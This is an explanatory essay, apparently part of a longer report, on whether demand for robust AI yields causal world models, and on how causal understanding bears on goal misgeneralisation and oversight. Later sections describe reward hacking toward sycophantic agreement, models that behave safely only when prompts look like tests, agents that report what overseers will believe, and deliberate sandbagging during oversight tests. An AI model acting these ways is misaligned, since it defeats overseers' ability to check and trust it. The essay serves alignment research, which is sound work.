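*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that stay in one environment but can reach many different goals in it. These agents act repeatedly, and their actions change the environment, which has a finite number of states. A world model is the full set of probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. It is a limited kind of causal model, because it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions but not of every other intervention.

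A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of d if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance.

Suppose we want to know how often a robot's grip succeeds. We offer it a choice of two tasks. It can raise its left arm and then make N attempts of which at most k succeed, or raise its right arm and then make N attempts of which more than k succeed. The arm it raises shows which outcome it is betting on. As we increase k from zero, a perfect agent changes its bet when k reaches the median number of successes, and dividing that number by N gives an estimate P̂ of the probability P. For an imperfect agent,

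|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

If P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, which allow five attempts, and at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps, which allow 50. Even unreliable agents need accurate knowledge for long goals. If the failure rate d is 0.9, the error is still at most 0.07 for goals of 901 steps.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, d = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be almost 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn unlikely transitions, but many of the accidents that matter most for safety are unlikely.

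The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose a robot must press whichever of two buttons is more likely to open a door on the next step. It only needs to rank the buttons, so it will make the same choice whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind put no limit on any single transition probability, because they are all consistent with a world in which every action has the same effects. Ranking people was likewise enough to choose whom to show Criteo's advertisements.

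The agent in the shop also made a single decision, yet its choices revealed exact probabilities because we could vary the odds by mixing shifts. Varying the odds forced it to weigh one effect against another. An agent that pursues long goals has to make similar comparisons. A product that faces few shifts and has only short goals may never need to make them.

To test their method, Richens and colleagues built an environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error in these estimates fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with an explicit world model learned from the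 data. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model the agent already uses, but offers little evidence about agents trained in other ways.

Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses that information to plan. The theorem would apply even to an agent that looked up every move in an enormous table.

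Reaching new goals in a familiar environment also takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed one. Suppose a boiler's state is its temperature and pressure. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can predict how turning a valve will change both by the next step, but not whether the temperature affects the pressure at any given moment. It can reach every goal without knowing that, until somebody intervenes on the temperature or the pressure. A firm in a stable business can therefore buy a very versatile agent that couldn't cope if the business changed.

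### Loosening the assumptions

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This suits a forecasting system, but *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which may change the traffic it drives through. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents able to adapt to shifts must have learned the causal model in such cases too. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

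Real systems are seldom told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that assuming agents are told makes their result stronger, because anything an agent must know with that help it must also know without it. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) show what else an agent needs when it must work out the shift itself. Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings with identical-looking junctions, and should turn left at the junction in one building and right in the other. A wrong turn wastes 10 minutes, and the robot loses at most one minute on average in each building. It therefore takes the wrong turn at most 10% of the time in each, so its memory on reaching the junction must usually differ between the buildings. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distributions of its memory states must be at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8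 apart.

The robot's memory might hold only a label for each building, and nothing about why the routes differ. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the memory holds enough information to predict the value of each action for a rich set of additional test goals, it also contains the local effects of the robot's actions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that tracks the probability of each combination of state and shift, and shows that a standard planning technique still applies. Because the agent's design starts from a causal model, the paper doesn't show whether an agent could manage without one.

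The bound for agents with many goals was proved for agents that see the whole state of their environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. The new result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can toss a coin between two opposite bets and always have at least half the best possible chance of winning. Cifuentes also shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough.

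*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with low regret on average. Suppose one bet wins 80% of the time and the opposite bet 20%. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w loses 0.75w of the best possible success rate, so an agent that loses only 7.5% must choose correctly 90% of the time. If the bets instead win 51% and 49% of the time, an agent that always chooses wrongly loses only about 4%. To perform well on average, an agent must therefore know about differences that matter to its success in the tests it faces, but it can be wrong about the rest. Nayebi shows that when the agent sees only part of its environment, its memory must still distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions. The agent may still be unable to identify the underlying dynamics, because different hidden processes can produce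 the same observations.

We can't expect any real agent to be competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state and its goal will fall below any fixed standard once the goals are long enough. Small losses can compound. An agent that keeps 99% of the best possible success rate at each step has 37% of it left after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. This result is consistent with the earlier bound, which concerns goals up to a fixed length, but it limits how far anyone can use that bound.

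Lu and colleagues therefore look for guarantees about one transition at a time. On the web, success may depend on a few steps such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order. If an agent does well on goals that isolate one transition, the error in that part of its world model is at most

1 ÷ (2(n + 1)(1 − 2d)) + P(1 − P) × d ÷ (1 − 2d).

For P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and n = 11, this bound is 0.08, compared with 0.24 under the earlier one, though 0.03 of it remains however long the goals get. The certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to confirm that an agent understands a step only if the tester already knows that probability.

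### What demand for robustness pays for

These results support a conditional version of the theoretical half of the second premise. A customer who pays for robustness pays indirectly for causal models, but only to the extent that the customer demands robustness to a broad range of changes. In an environment with 20 yes-or-no variables, a local intervention can leave each one alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or reverse it. That makes about a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures of them, and Richens and Everitt assume the agent has low regret under all of them. A retailer may care about only five changes, such as a heatwave or the loss of a supplier, and a developer could train a system on examples of each. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

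The goals in the other theorem are also unlike anything customers order, such as having a robot succeed at most 23 times out of 50. The theorem requires competence at only a small set of such goals, and Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably work too. It is an open question whether the tasks businesses pay for form such a set, and the market argument depends heavily on the answer.

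Sellers of general-purpose AI have more reason than any one of their customers to make it cope with many kinds of change. A hospital, a farm and a bank may each need a system to handle only a few, but a company that sells the same model to all three has to prepare it for all of their changes. At some point, training the model to learn the causes may cost the company less than preparing it for each change separately. This seems the most promising way for ordinary demand to lead to causal models. The incentive is weaker for rare conditions, which hardly affect the average performance that most customers see.

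The theorems guarantee knowledge of the effects of interventions, but not of counterfactuals. No experiment on the weather could show whether a customer who bought an ice cream in sunshine would have bought one under cloud, and neither could the choices of a perfect agent. Nayebi proves that knowing exactly what each action does is not generally enough to determine what a different action would have done in the same case. The exception is an environment in which the outcome of every action is certain.

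This limit matters when a court or regulator asks whether a system's decision harmed a particular patient. Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models extracted from capable agents could support formal definitions of harm, intent and deception. But their theorems don't guarantee that the agent has learned what would otherwise have happened to that patient, which some definitions of harm depend on. Customers who reward only good decisions give developers no reason to add this knowledge.

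Neither result constrains the agent's goal. Suppose the agent in the shop earned its dollar by preparing whichever item the customer did not want. It would reverse all its choices but switch at the same values of q, so we would recover the same causal model.

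## How well current AI systems reason about causes and counterfactuals

The theorems describe agents that already cope with changed conditions, but they don't establish whether the AI systems on sale are such agents. The market argument also depends on how those systems acquired any causal knowledge they have. Developers trained them to predict text and then to complete useful tasks. If that training also produced causal reasoning, ordinary demand was enough to produce it; otherwise, some buyer has to want it enough to pay for it separately.

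In 2022 Kirk and Krueger gave a reason to expect that it would not come along.

### Why more data might not help

At the time, developers built large models mainly by minimising the average prediction error on a huge, fixed dataset. Kirk and Krueger argue that this pushes a model towards spurious correlations when a cause is missing from the data. In their example, the data includes people's clothes and purchases but not the hot weather that leads them to wear shorts and buy ice cream. The model then makes the smallest average error by treating shorts as a sign that someone will buy ice cream.

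The obvious remedy is more varied data. Suppose the dataset contains equal numbers of customers from the shop's two towns, with sun on 80% and 20% of days. In the combined records, 90% of people in shorts are there on a sunny day, so the model learns

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

The right figure is 68% in the first town and 52% in the second. The model is wrong in both, although its data came from both, and a billion more records of the same kind would only fix the estimate more firmly at 64%. That estimate is right only for a town with sun on half its days, the average in the training data. To do better, the model must see the weather, or at least a label telling it which town each record came from. (Ordinary text often carries such labels, since a page about a seaside shop tends to mention the sea, so the problem may be milder for language models than for the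 shop.)

A forecast that is off by four points does little harm, but the problem is more serious when a developer uses the predictor as an agent, because the agent's own actions create a distribution shift. Once the agent starts handing out shorts, shorts are no longer a sign of sunshine, and nothing in its training data shows what happens next. Kirk and Krueger saw the same problem in language models, which learn from documents that people wrote. If a model makes a mistake early in an answer, it continues as though a knowledgeable person had written the mistake, and so makes more errors.

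They were unsure whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) could override the spurious correlations, and they considered this the most important open question. They also thought causal confusion was more likely to prevent AI from reasoning with human concepts than to prevent it from becoming highly competent.

### What a model can learn by reading

The AI researcher Owain Evans replied that the text these models learn from is full of causal knowledge. A model has to learn general principles, such as that correlation is not causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides, to predict the text well. It could then make reasonable guesses about the results of its own actions, and a smaller amount of training by interaction would improve them. Evans said he had learned science from books and papers, without running controlled trials.

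Kirk and Krueger answered that models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, which takes some causal reasoning, but they doubted that the skill would be robust. They were more sceptical that a model would use what it had learned about causes from text in its internal reasoning, though they found this plausible and wanted to see a demonstration. For example, a model might correctly explain why giving away shorts wastes money but still buy them when put in charge of the budget.

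Another reader objected that a deep network can infer a variable it has never observed, as Mendel inferred hereditary factors before anyone discovered the role of DNA. The reply was that a network with only fixed data can guess at such variables but can't run experiments, as Mendel did, to find out which guess is right.

A year later, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came close to providing the missing demonstration. Each task had five variables with unknown causal links. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then chose the change that would raise a target variable the most. The agent learned only to imitate the expert's actions. D never influenced E in the training examples. In the test, E depended most strongly on D, and the agent had to discover this through its own experiments.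 It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple correlations or rules of thumb.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Chinchilla had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples covering two of these features, it could solve cases where the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

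These data were less passive than they sound, because they recorded other people's interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental results when we only read about them. Kirk and Krueger can therefore be right about the shop and Evans about the internet, because the shop's records contain no experiments, while the internet contains many trial reports and accounts of people fixing broken software. The agent also had to be able to experiment during the test, not just watch. Lampinen and colleagues expected models that learn by acting to develop more robust strategies than models that only read.

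### Copying experts and trying things out

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learner that imitates an expert has no guarantee of performing as well when the expert can see something the learner can't. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested this on simulated robots that learned to cross mazes while hidden wind or earth tremors disturbed them. When the pattern of disturbances changed, the success rate of every ordinary imitation method fell to nearly 0%. Versions that corrected for the hidden cause kept much more of their performance, although one of them failed completely in the mazes with humanoid robots even without that change.

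Larger models and datasets do help with a milder form of the problem. Suppose a driving program learns from a record that shows both the road and the car's own brake light. The light is nearly always on while the driver is braking, so the program may learn to brake because the light is on. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) built a toy version of this task. Neural networks with several layers learned to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light, and deeper ones learned this faster. The simplest network, with no hidden layers, made no progress, even though it could represent the right answer.

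Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play video games, using thousands of hours of human play. A model can predict the next key press from the previous ones without using the screen images. To detect this, they replaced some screen images with images from other scenes and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Predictions depended more on the screen as models and datasets grew, except when there was very little data.

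This is encouraging, but it doesn't answer Kirk and Krueger's argument, which concerned causes that the model can't see. In the toy task, the obstacle is visible, and the record includes moments when the light is on and the road is clear. The test on games also measures only whether the model relies on the screen, and a model could rely on something irrelevant in the picture.

In a later forum discussion, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a participant used the 2022 argument to suggest that companies were scaling the wrong thing. Models were learning P(X | Y) from a static dataset, the participant argued, but a system that deals with users needs P(X | do(A)), the effects of its own actions. Companies' shift toward reinforcement learning provided a more direct answer, because this kind of training supplies data on the effects of a model's actions. The model tries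 an action, such as running a program it has written, and receives a score. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely.

Training on self-generated data has a large statistical advantage over training on records of human decisions. A person may have acted on something that the record leaves out. A model that generates its own data chooses each action only from its input, so no hidden fact can influence both the choice and the result. Among cases that look the same to the model, the difference in results between two actions is therefore a causal effect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) suggests, without offering measurements, that predicting text may give language models an implicit model of the world, which training by interaction can strengthen.

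Kirk and Krueger's premise that training uses only fixed data therefore no longer holds for leading models. But the new data cover only the actions that developers let a model practise. For example, a model can run a million programs in a day and see which ones crash, but it can't try out a million doses of a drug. The goals a model learns from the scores are a separate question from what it learns about causes.

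### Tests of language models

A language model can be good at causal questions in several ways. It may recall from its training text that sunny weather increases ice cream sales. Given a shop's data and a diagram of what influences what, it may calculate that 58% of customers would buy ice cream if everybody wore shorts. Or it may work out what drives sales in a shop unlike any described in its training text. Only the last ability would help much when conditions change in a way nobody has written down.

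Early tests used questions about everyday causes, so they could not separate reasoning from recall. To address this, Jin and colleagues released CLADDER in 2023, a program that generates new yes-or-no questions about stated causal diagrams and probabilities. They concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes. Scores were slightly above chance at first but rose steadily, and current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%.

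Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, examined what those scores mean. Many CLADDER questions give two probabilities and ask whether an intervention will increase or decrease something. Comparing the two numbers and checking for the word "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal diagram. A random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, got 87% right from surface features of the questions. Four open models that had scored between 52% and 64% all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Copies of CLADDER data are widely available online, so commercial models may well have been trained on similar examples. Clarke and colleagues cite another group's report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLADDER-style output without being asked.

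They also removed the causal diagram and background from each question, which should make it unanswerable, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This result reflects worse on the benchmark than on the models, because an expert given the question without its diagram would probably also compare the two numbers, and would usually be right. The effect of removing single words is harder to excuse. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question about other things, it was right only 8% of the time even before any words were removed.

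Clarke and colleagues tested leading models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. But the prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have kept them from working through the problems. The random forest scored 79.1% after training only on CLADDER, so CounterBench also has shortcuts, and a high score on it would also be weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning.

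Training improves models' ability to calculate from a given causal diagram. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) trained models on up to 64,800 questions about interventions and counterfactuals in simulated systems. Accuracy rose with the number of questions, and starting with small systems before moving to larger ones worked best. A developer could add this kind of training in causal reasoning if customers asked for it.

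Open-ended questions are harder to answer well with a trick. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. No single answer is correct, so they scored the reasoning. One score is the percentage of causal steps that the answer properly supports. The other rates the whole answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether it sticks to the imagined premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score averages the two.

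| Model | Supported steps, science and technology | Supported steps, history and society | Final score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 57.4% | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1% | 57.7% | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 52.3% | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 49.5% | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9% | 49.4% | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7% | 49.6% | 52.0 |

The models typically failed by skipping the mechanism between a cause and its supposed effect, or by slipping back into describing the actual world instead of the hypothetical one. The scores call for some caution because GPT-5.4 did all the grading and the top-scoring model comes from the same company. A step also counts as supported if the answer spells out the connection, even if the connection is false, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 doesn't mean that a third of its conclusions were false. Newer models may do better.

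There is less evidence about how models perform in unfamiliar settings. Clarke and colleagues mention a 2025 test of causal problems built from smaller parts, in which OpenAI's o1 was the only model that did not do worse as the problems became more complex. Chinchilla's success with the third feature does show generalisation, but there were only three features to choose from. A buyer could not infer from either result how a model would perform in a business whose workings it has to discover.

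### Changing the world inside a simulator

Researchers can test for causal knowledge more cleanly in systems that learn to simulate an environment, because they can change something in the environment and check whether the system's world model predicts what follows.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from traffic. The car in the next lane moves off whenever the light turns green, so a model may learn to accelerate because that car moved. Ghosh proposes making the demonstrators act at random for a share σ of the time, which breaks the link between what they intend and what they do. In three tasks where several agents had to coordinate, prediction errors fell as σ rose, by up to a factor of about a hundred when the agents later behaved adversarially. Ghosh also proves an upper limit on the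 error that is inversely proportional to the square root of σ, so raising the share of random actions from 5% to 20% halves the limit.

Ghosh then compared 1,240 trained models. Those with a more accurate causal diagram made better predictions, but only because more random actions improved both the diagrams and the predictions. Among models trained with the same σ, the relationship disappeared, and a model with no diagram did just as well on the same data. An accurate diagram did help when the model saw only part of the environment and when the layout changed. Models with a wrong diagram did worse than models with none.

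*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from building in causal structure. The researchers altered the state of a simulated scene, for instance by moving one of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, and asked each model to pick the resulting image from a set of candidates. They call this a counterfactual test, though it only requires predicting the effect of an intervention. Adding a module that organises internal variables into a causal diagram raised one ordinary world model's accuracy on this test from 11% to 41%. The model's ordinary predictions stayed competitive, so a customer who checked only those would have had little reason to prefer the version with the module.

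The two results may not conflict. Ding and colleagues' module could also learn from the simulator's true state during training, where that was available, which may explain part of the gain. Ghosh also found that causal structure helped when conditions changed. In both studies, how well a model predicted familiar data was a poor guide to how well it predicted outcomes after an intervention.

### By-product or purchase

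Judging by the commercial record, causal reasoning in current models looks much more like a by-product than something customers paid for. Developers trained models on text to make them generally capable, and some of that text happened to contain explanations and experiments. They added reinforcement learning to improve performance on tasks such as coding, which also showed models the results of their own actions. If customers had been paying for causal reasoning specifically, we would expect developers to advertise tests of it that a random forest can't pass, and to have trained away a weakness that improves with practice. They may be doing some of this privately, and a by-product can still be valuable. Evans was at least partly right that models would acquire causal skills without anyone designing them to.

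If models learn causal reasoning as a by-product, they should learn it best in software, where trials are quick and easy to run, and less well in fields where people can only observe and argue. The what-if test fits this pattern, since all six models supported fewer of their causal steps in history and society than in science and technology, but the marking scheme makes this weak evidence.

Demand could fill the gaps, but collecting the data may mean accepting some worse decisions. Ghosh's best data came from demonstrators who spent part of their time doing something other than what they thought best. A software company can let its agents do that all day on a spare computer, but banks and hospitals have far less room to experiment.

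## Alignment failures that shrink as causal understanding improves

The third premise of the market argument is that better causal understanding reduces alignment failures. The best evidence for it comes from agents that learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. If the developer separates that thing from the reward, the agent can learn the right goal. Experiments with a simple video game show that a little separation can be enough.

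### A coin at the end of the level

The game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact. Collecting the coin earns the only reward and ends the level.

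*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Touching the coin was the only cause of reward, but running right had always led to the coin during training and was probably easier to learn.

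To find out what the agents were pursuing, the researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The same training process had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, with the agent's actions aimed at moving right and its reward estimates tied to the wall.

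The score alone can hide this failure. The replication *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. But the coin often lies in the path of a character running right, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The standard agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and more randomisation helped further. If an agent that just runs right collects 59% of moved coins by accident, it misses the coin in only 0.8% of all training levels (0.02 × 0.41), so agents needed to lose very little reward to learn the difference. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level still learned to collect them everywhere.

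Moving the coin is an intervention on its position, and it shows the agent which of two previously correlated things brings the reward. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a related experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. It kept relying on location when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

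Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training can accept an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is meant to reach cheese in a maze, each level pays at most 1, and training stops once the agent's average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of levels, an agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may accept it. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. In their experiments, for ordinary training to teach the intended goal, such levels had to make up about 10% of the total in two maze games and about 1% in a third.

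Another method searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, then trains the agent on them. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is far from the corner, so the method shows it many such levels. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the wrong goal from the right one. When the method had to estimate that score in the most complicated game, it did worse than ordinary training.

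This supports the third premise, because a more capable system should be better at finding situations that expose a wrong goal. The developer must still reward the right behaviour in those situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this reward is reliable.

The variety may also have to come early. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch an object of a particular colour and shape from a maze. They retrained most of them to fetch a second object, then tested which of two objects each agent would choose. Preferences for features of the first object survived the retraining, even when those features no longer helped. If both training objects were red, agents also learned a much weaker preference for the second object's shape than they otherwise would have. A developer who discovers a spurious correlation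 late may therefore find it hard to train away an agent's reliance on it.

### The same mistake in a language model

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to score answers. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model may learn to reward agreement. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tested an extreme version of this problem by pairing correct answers in the training data with the phrase "Yes, you are right." A model trained in the ordinary way tended to produce the phrase, even though it did not make an answer correct. Causal reward models, which are meant to give the same score when only an irrelevant feature changes, reduced its use.

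*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training data that can make a reward model ignore irrelevant features. Some pairs of answers differ mainly in one quality that matters. For other pairs, the researchers take two answers to the same question, attach them to an unrelated question, and label them a tie. If the reward model scores answers with bullet points higher, the ties train it to give bullet points no credit when the answer is irrelevant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports similar success with answer length, a well-known spurious feature in mathematical problems. Its causal reward model gave short and long answers nearly the same average score.

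A language model can also benefit from a written description of the problem. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to judge reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with higher ratings, then reversed the pattern in the test. Describing the pattern in the training prompts made the model rely on it less afterwards, and worked better than telling the model what kind of rating to give. Perhaps the model treated the pattern as part of those instructions and so did not apply it generally. A coin-collecting agent could not have used such a description, so greater understanding does seem to help here.

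But the researchers knew which correlation was spurious in each of these cases, and a developer may not. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned to use writing style as a cue, behaving safely in what looked like a test but unsafely in what looked like ordinary use. An auditor who writes formal prompts could miss the unsafe behaviour. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training on many imperfect measures of the intended behaviour, then testing on measures held out of training. This could reveal a spurious correlation that nobody suspected.

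### Foreseeing side effects and harm

Causal knowledge can help a system that already has the right goal. Suppose an agent in a shop must sell ice cream without wasting food. If it empties the freezer to make room, not knowing that this will spoil the soup, it will waste food despite its goal. In an introduction to their research on causality and AI safety, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues point out that harm, manipulation and deception are causal concepts, since they concern how someone influenced a person's well-being, actions or beliefs.

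Harm also involves a counterfactual, because a bad outcome may have been on its way regardless. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure an action's harm by comparing it with a default, such as giving no treatment. If U is how well the person fares, the expected harm is

h = E[max(0, U under the default − U under the action)].

Because of the maximum, only cases where the person would have been better off under the default count as harm. Cases where they would have been worse off count as benefit, and benefit minus harm is the ordinary average effect of the action.

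Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it.

| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
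| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

An agent that only counts recoveries has no reason to prefer either treatment, although doctors would choose the first. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. Suppose an improved treatment 2 cures 84% and kills 16%. Its expected harm is 0.08, so it scores 0.84 − 0.08λ, compared with 0.80 for treatment 1. The agent should still choose treatment 1 if λ is above 0.5, meaning it counts a death caused by treatment as more than 1.5 times as bad as a death from the disease.

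Richens and colleagues applied the same idea to a model of the drug aripiprazole based on data from randomised trials. They found that a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%. They also proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that any objective that ignores what would have happened otherwise can favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in conditions, even if the system is retrained on the new data. If they are right, a system needs counterfactual reasoning to avoid harm reliably.

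But, as with the ice cream and the weather, no trial can supply the counterfactual. A trial of either treatment would show 50% of patients recovering without treatment and 80% with it. Those figures are consistent with a treatment that harms anywhere between 0% and 20% of patients. The 10% harm figure for treatment 2 assumes that the treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not. To check that assumption, the system needs to know how the drug works.

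The definition also depends on the default. Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, but compared with a drug that cures everyone, it harms the 20% of patients who die. The simplest version can also miss harm. If a doctor gives a patient the wrong drug, and a colleague would otherwise have given the same one, the mistake doesn't count as harm because the patient would have been no better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition based on both the comparison and what actually caused the outcome. Richens and colleagues handle complicated cases with a version of their measure that follows particular causal paths.

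### Checking an agent's plans

An agent's causal knowledge could also help the people who oversee it. Richens, Abel and colleagues showed in 2025 that a tester can estimate an agent's world model from its choices between tasks. Suppose an overseer learns this way that restarting a company's server has a 5% chance of losing customers' orders. If the agent plans three restarts, the overseer can calculate that the plan has about a 14% chance of losing orders (1 − 0.95³) and reject it. This check works even if the agent's goal gives no weight to the orders, as long as the agent doesn't choose badly on purpose during the tests.

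Asking the agent what it expects to happen would be much easier, but training it to answer honestly brings back the problem of the coin. If developers reward answers that overseers judge to be true, the agent could learn to report either what it knows or what the overseers will believe, and the two match whenever the overseers are right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce the wrong goal when it can't be distinguished from the right one in the training environment.

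Estimating the world model from choices avoids that problem, but it takes a lot of testing. Even the small environment in the 2025 experiment had 2,000 transition probabilities, and an agent that browses the web faces vastly more. Overseers would probably have to concentrate on a few steps where mistakes would do serious harm.

### Do safety scores rise with capability?

These experiments show that developers can reduce some failures, but the market argument depends on failures falling as companies build more capable systems for their customers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this trend across the chat models of the time. They collected 26 models' scores on 12 tests of general capability, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much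 of the variation between models as possible, about 71%.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They set up every test so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
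|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 29% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 20% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards (human jailbreaks) | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

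(The calibration figure is a correlation with the models' accuracy on one knowledge test, not with the combined score.)

More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave may not, though they warn against assuming this without checking. More capable models also had more knowledge that could help someone make weapons, but this is nearly true by definition, since a model that knows more about biology generally also knows more that a weapon-maker could use.

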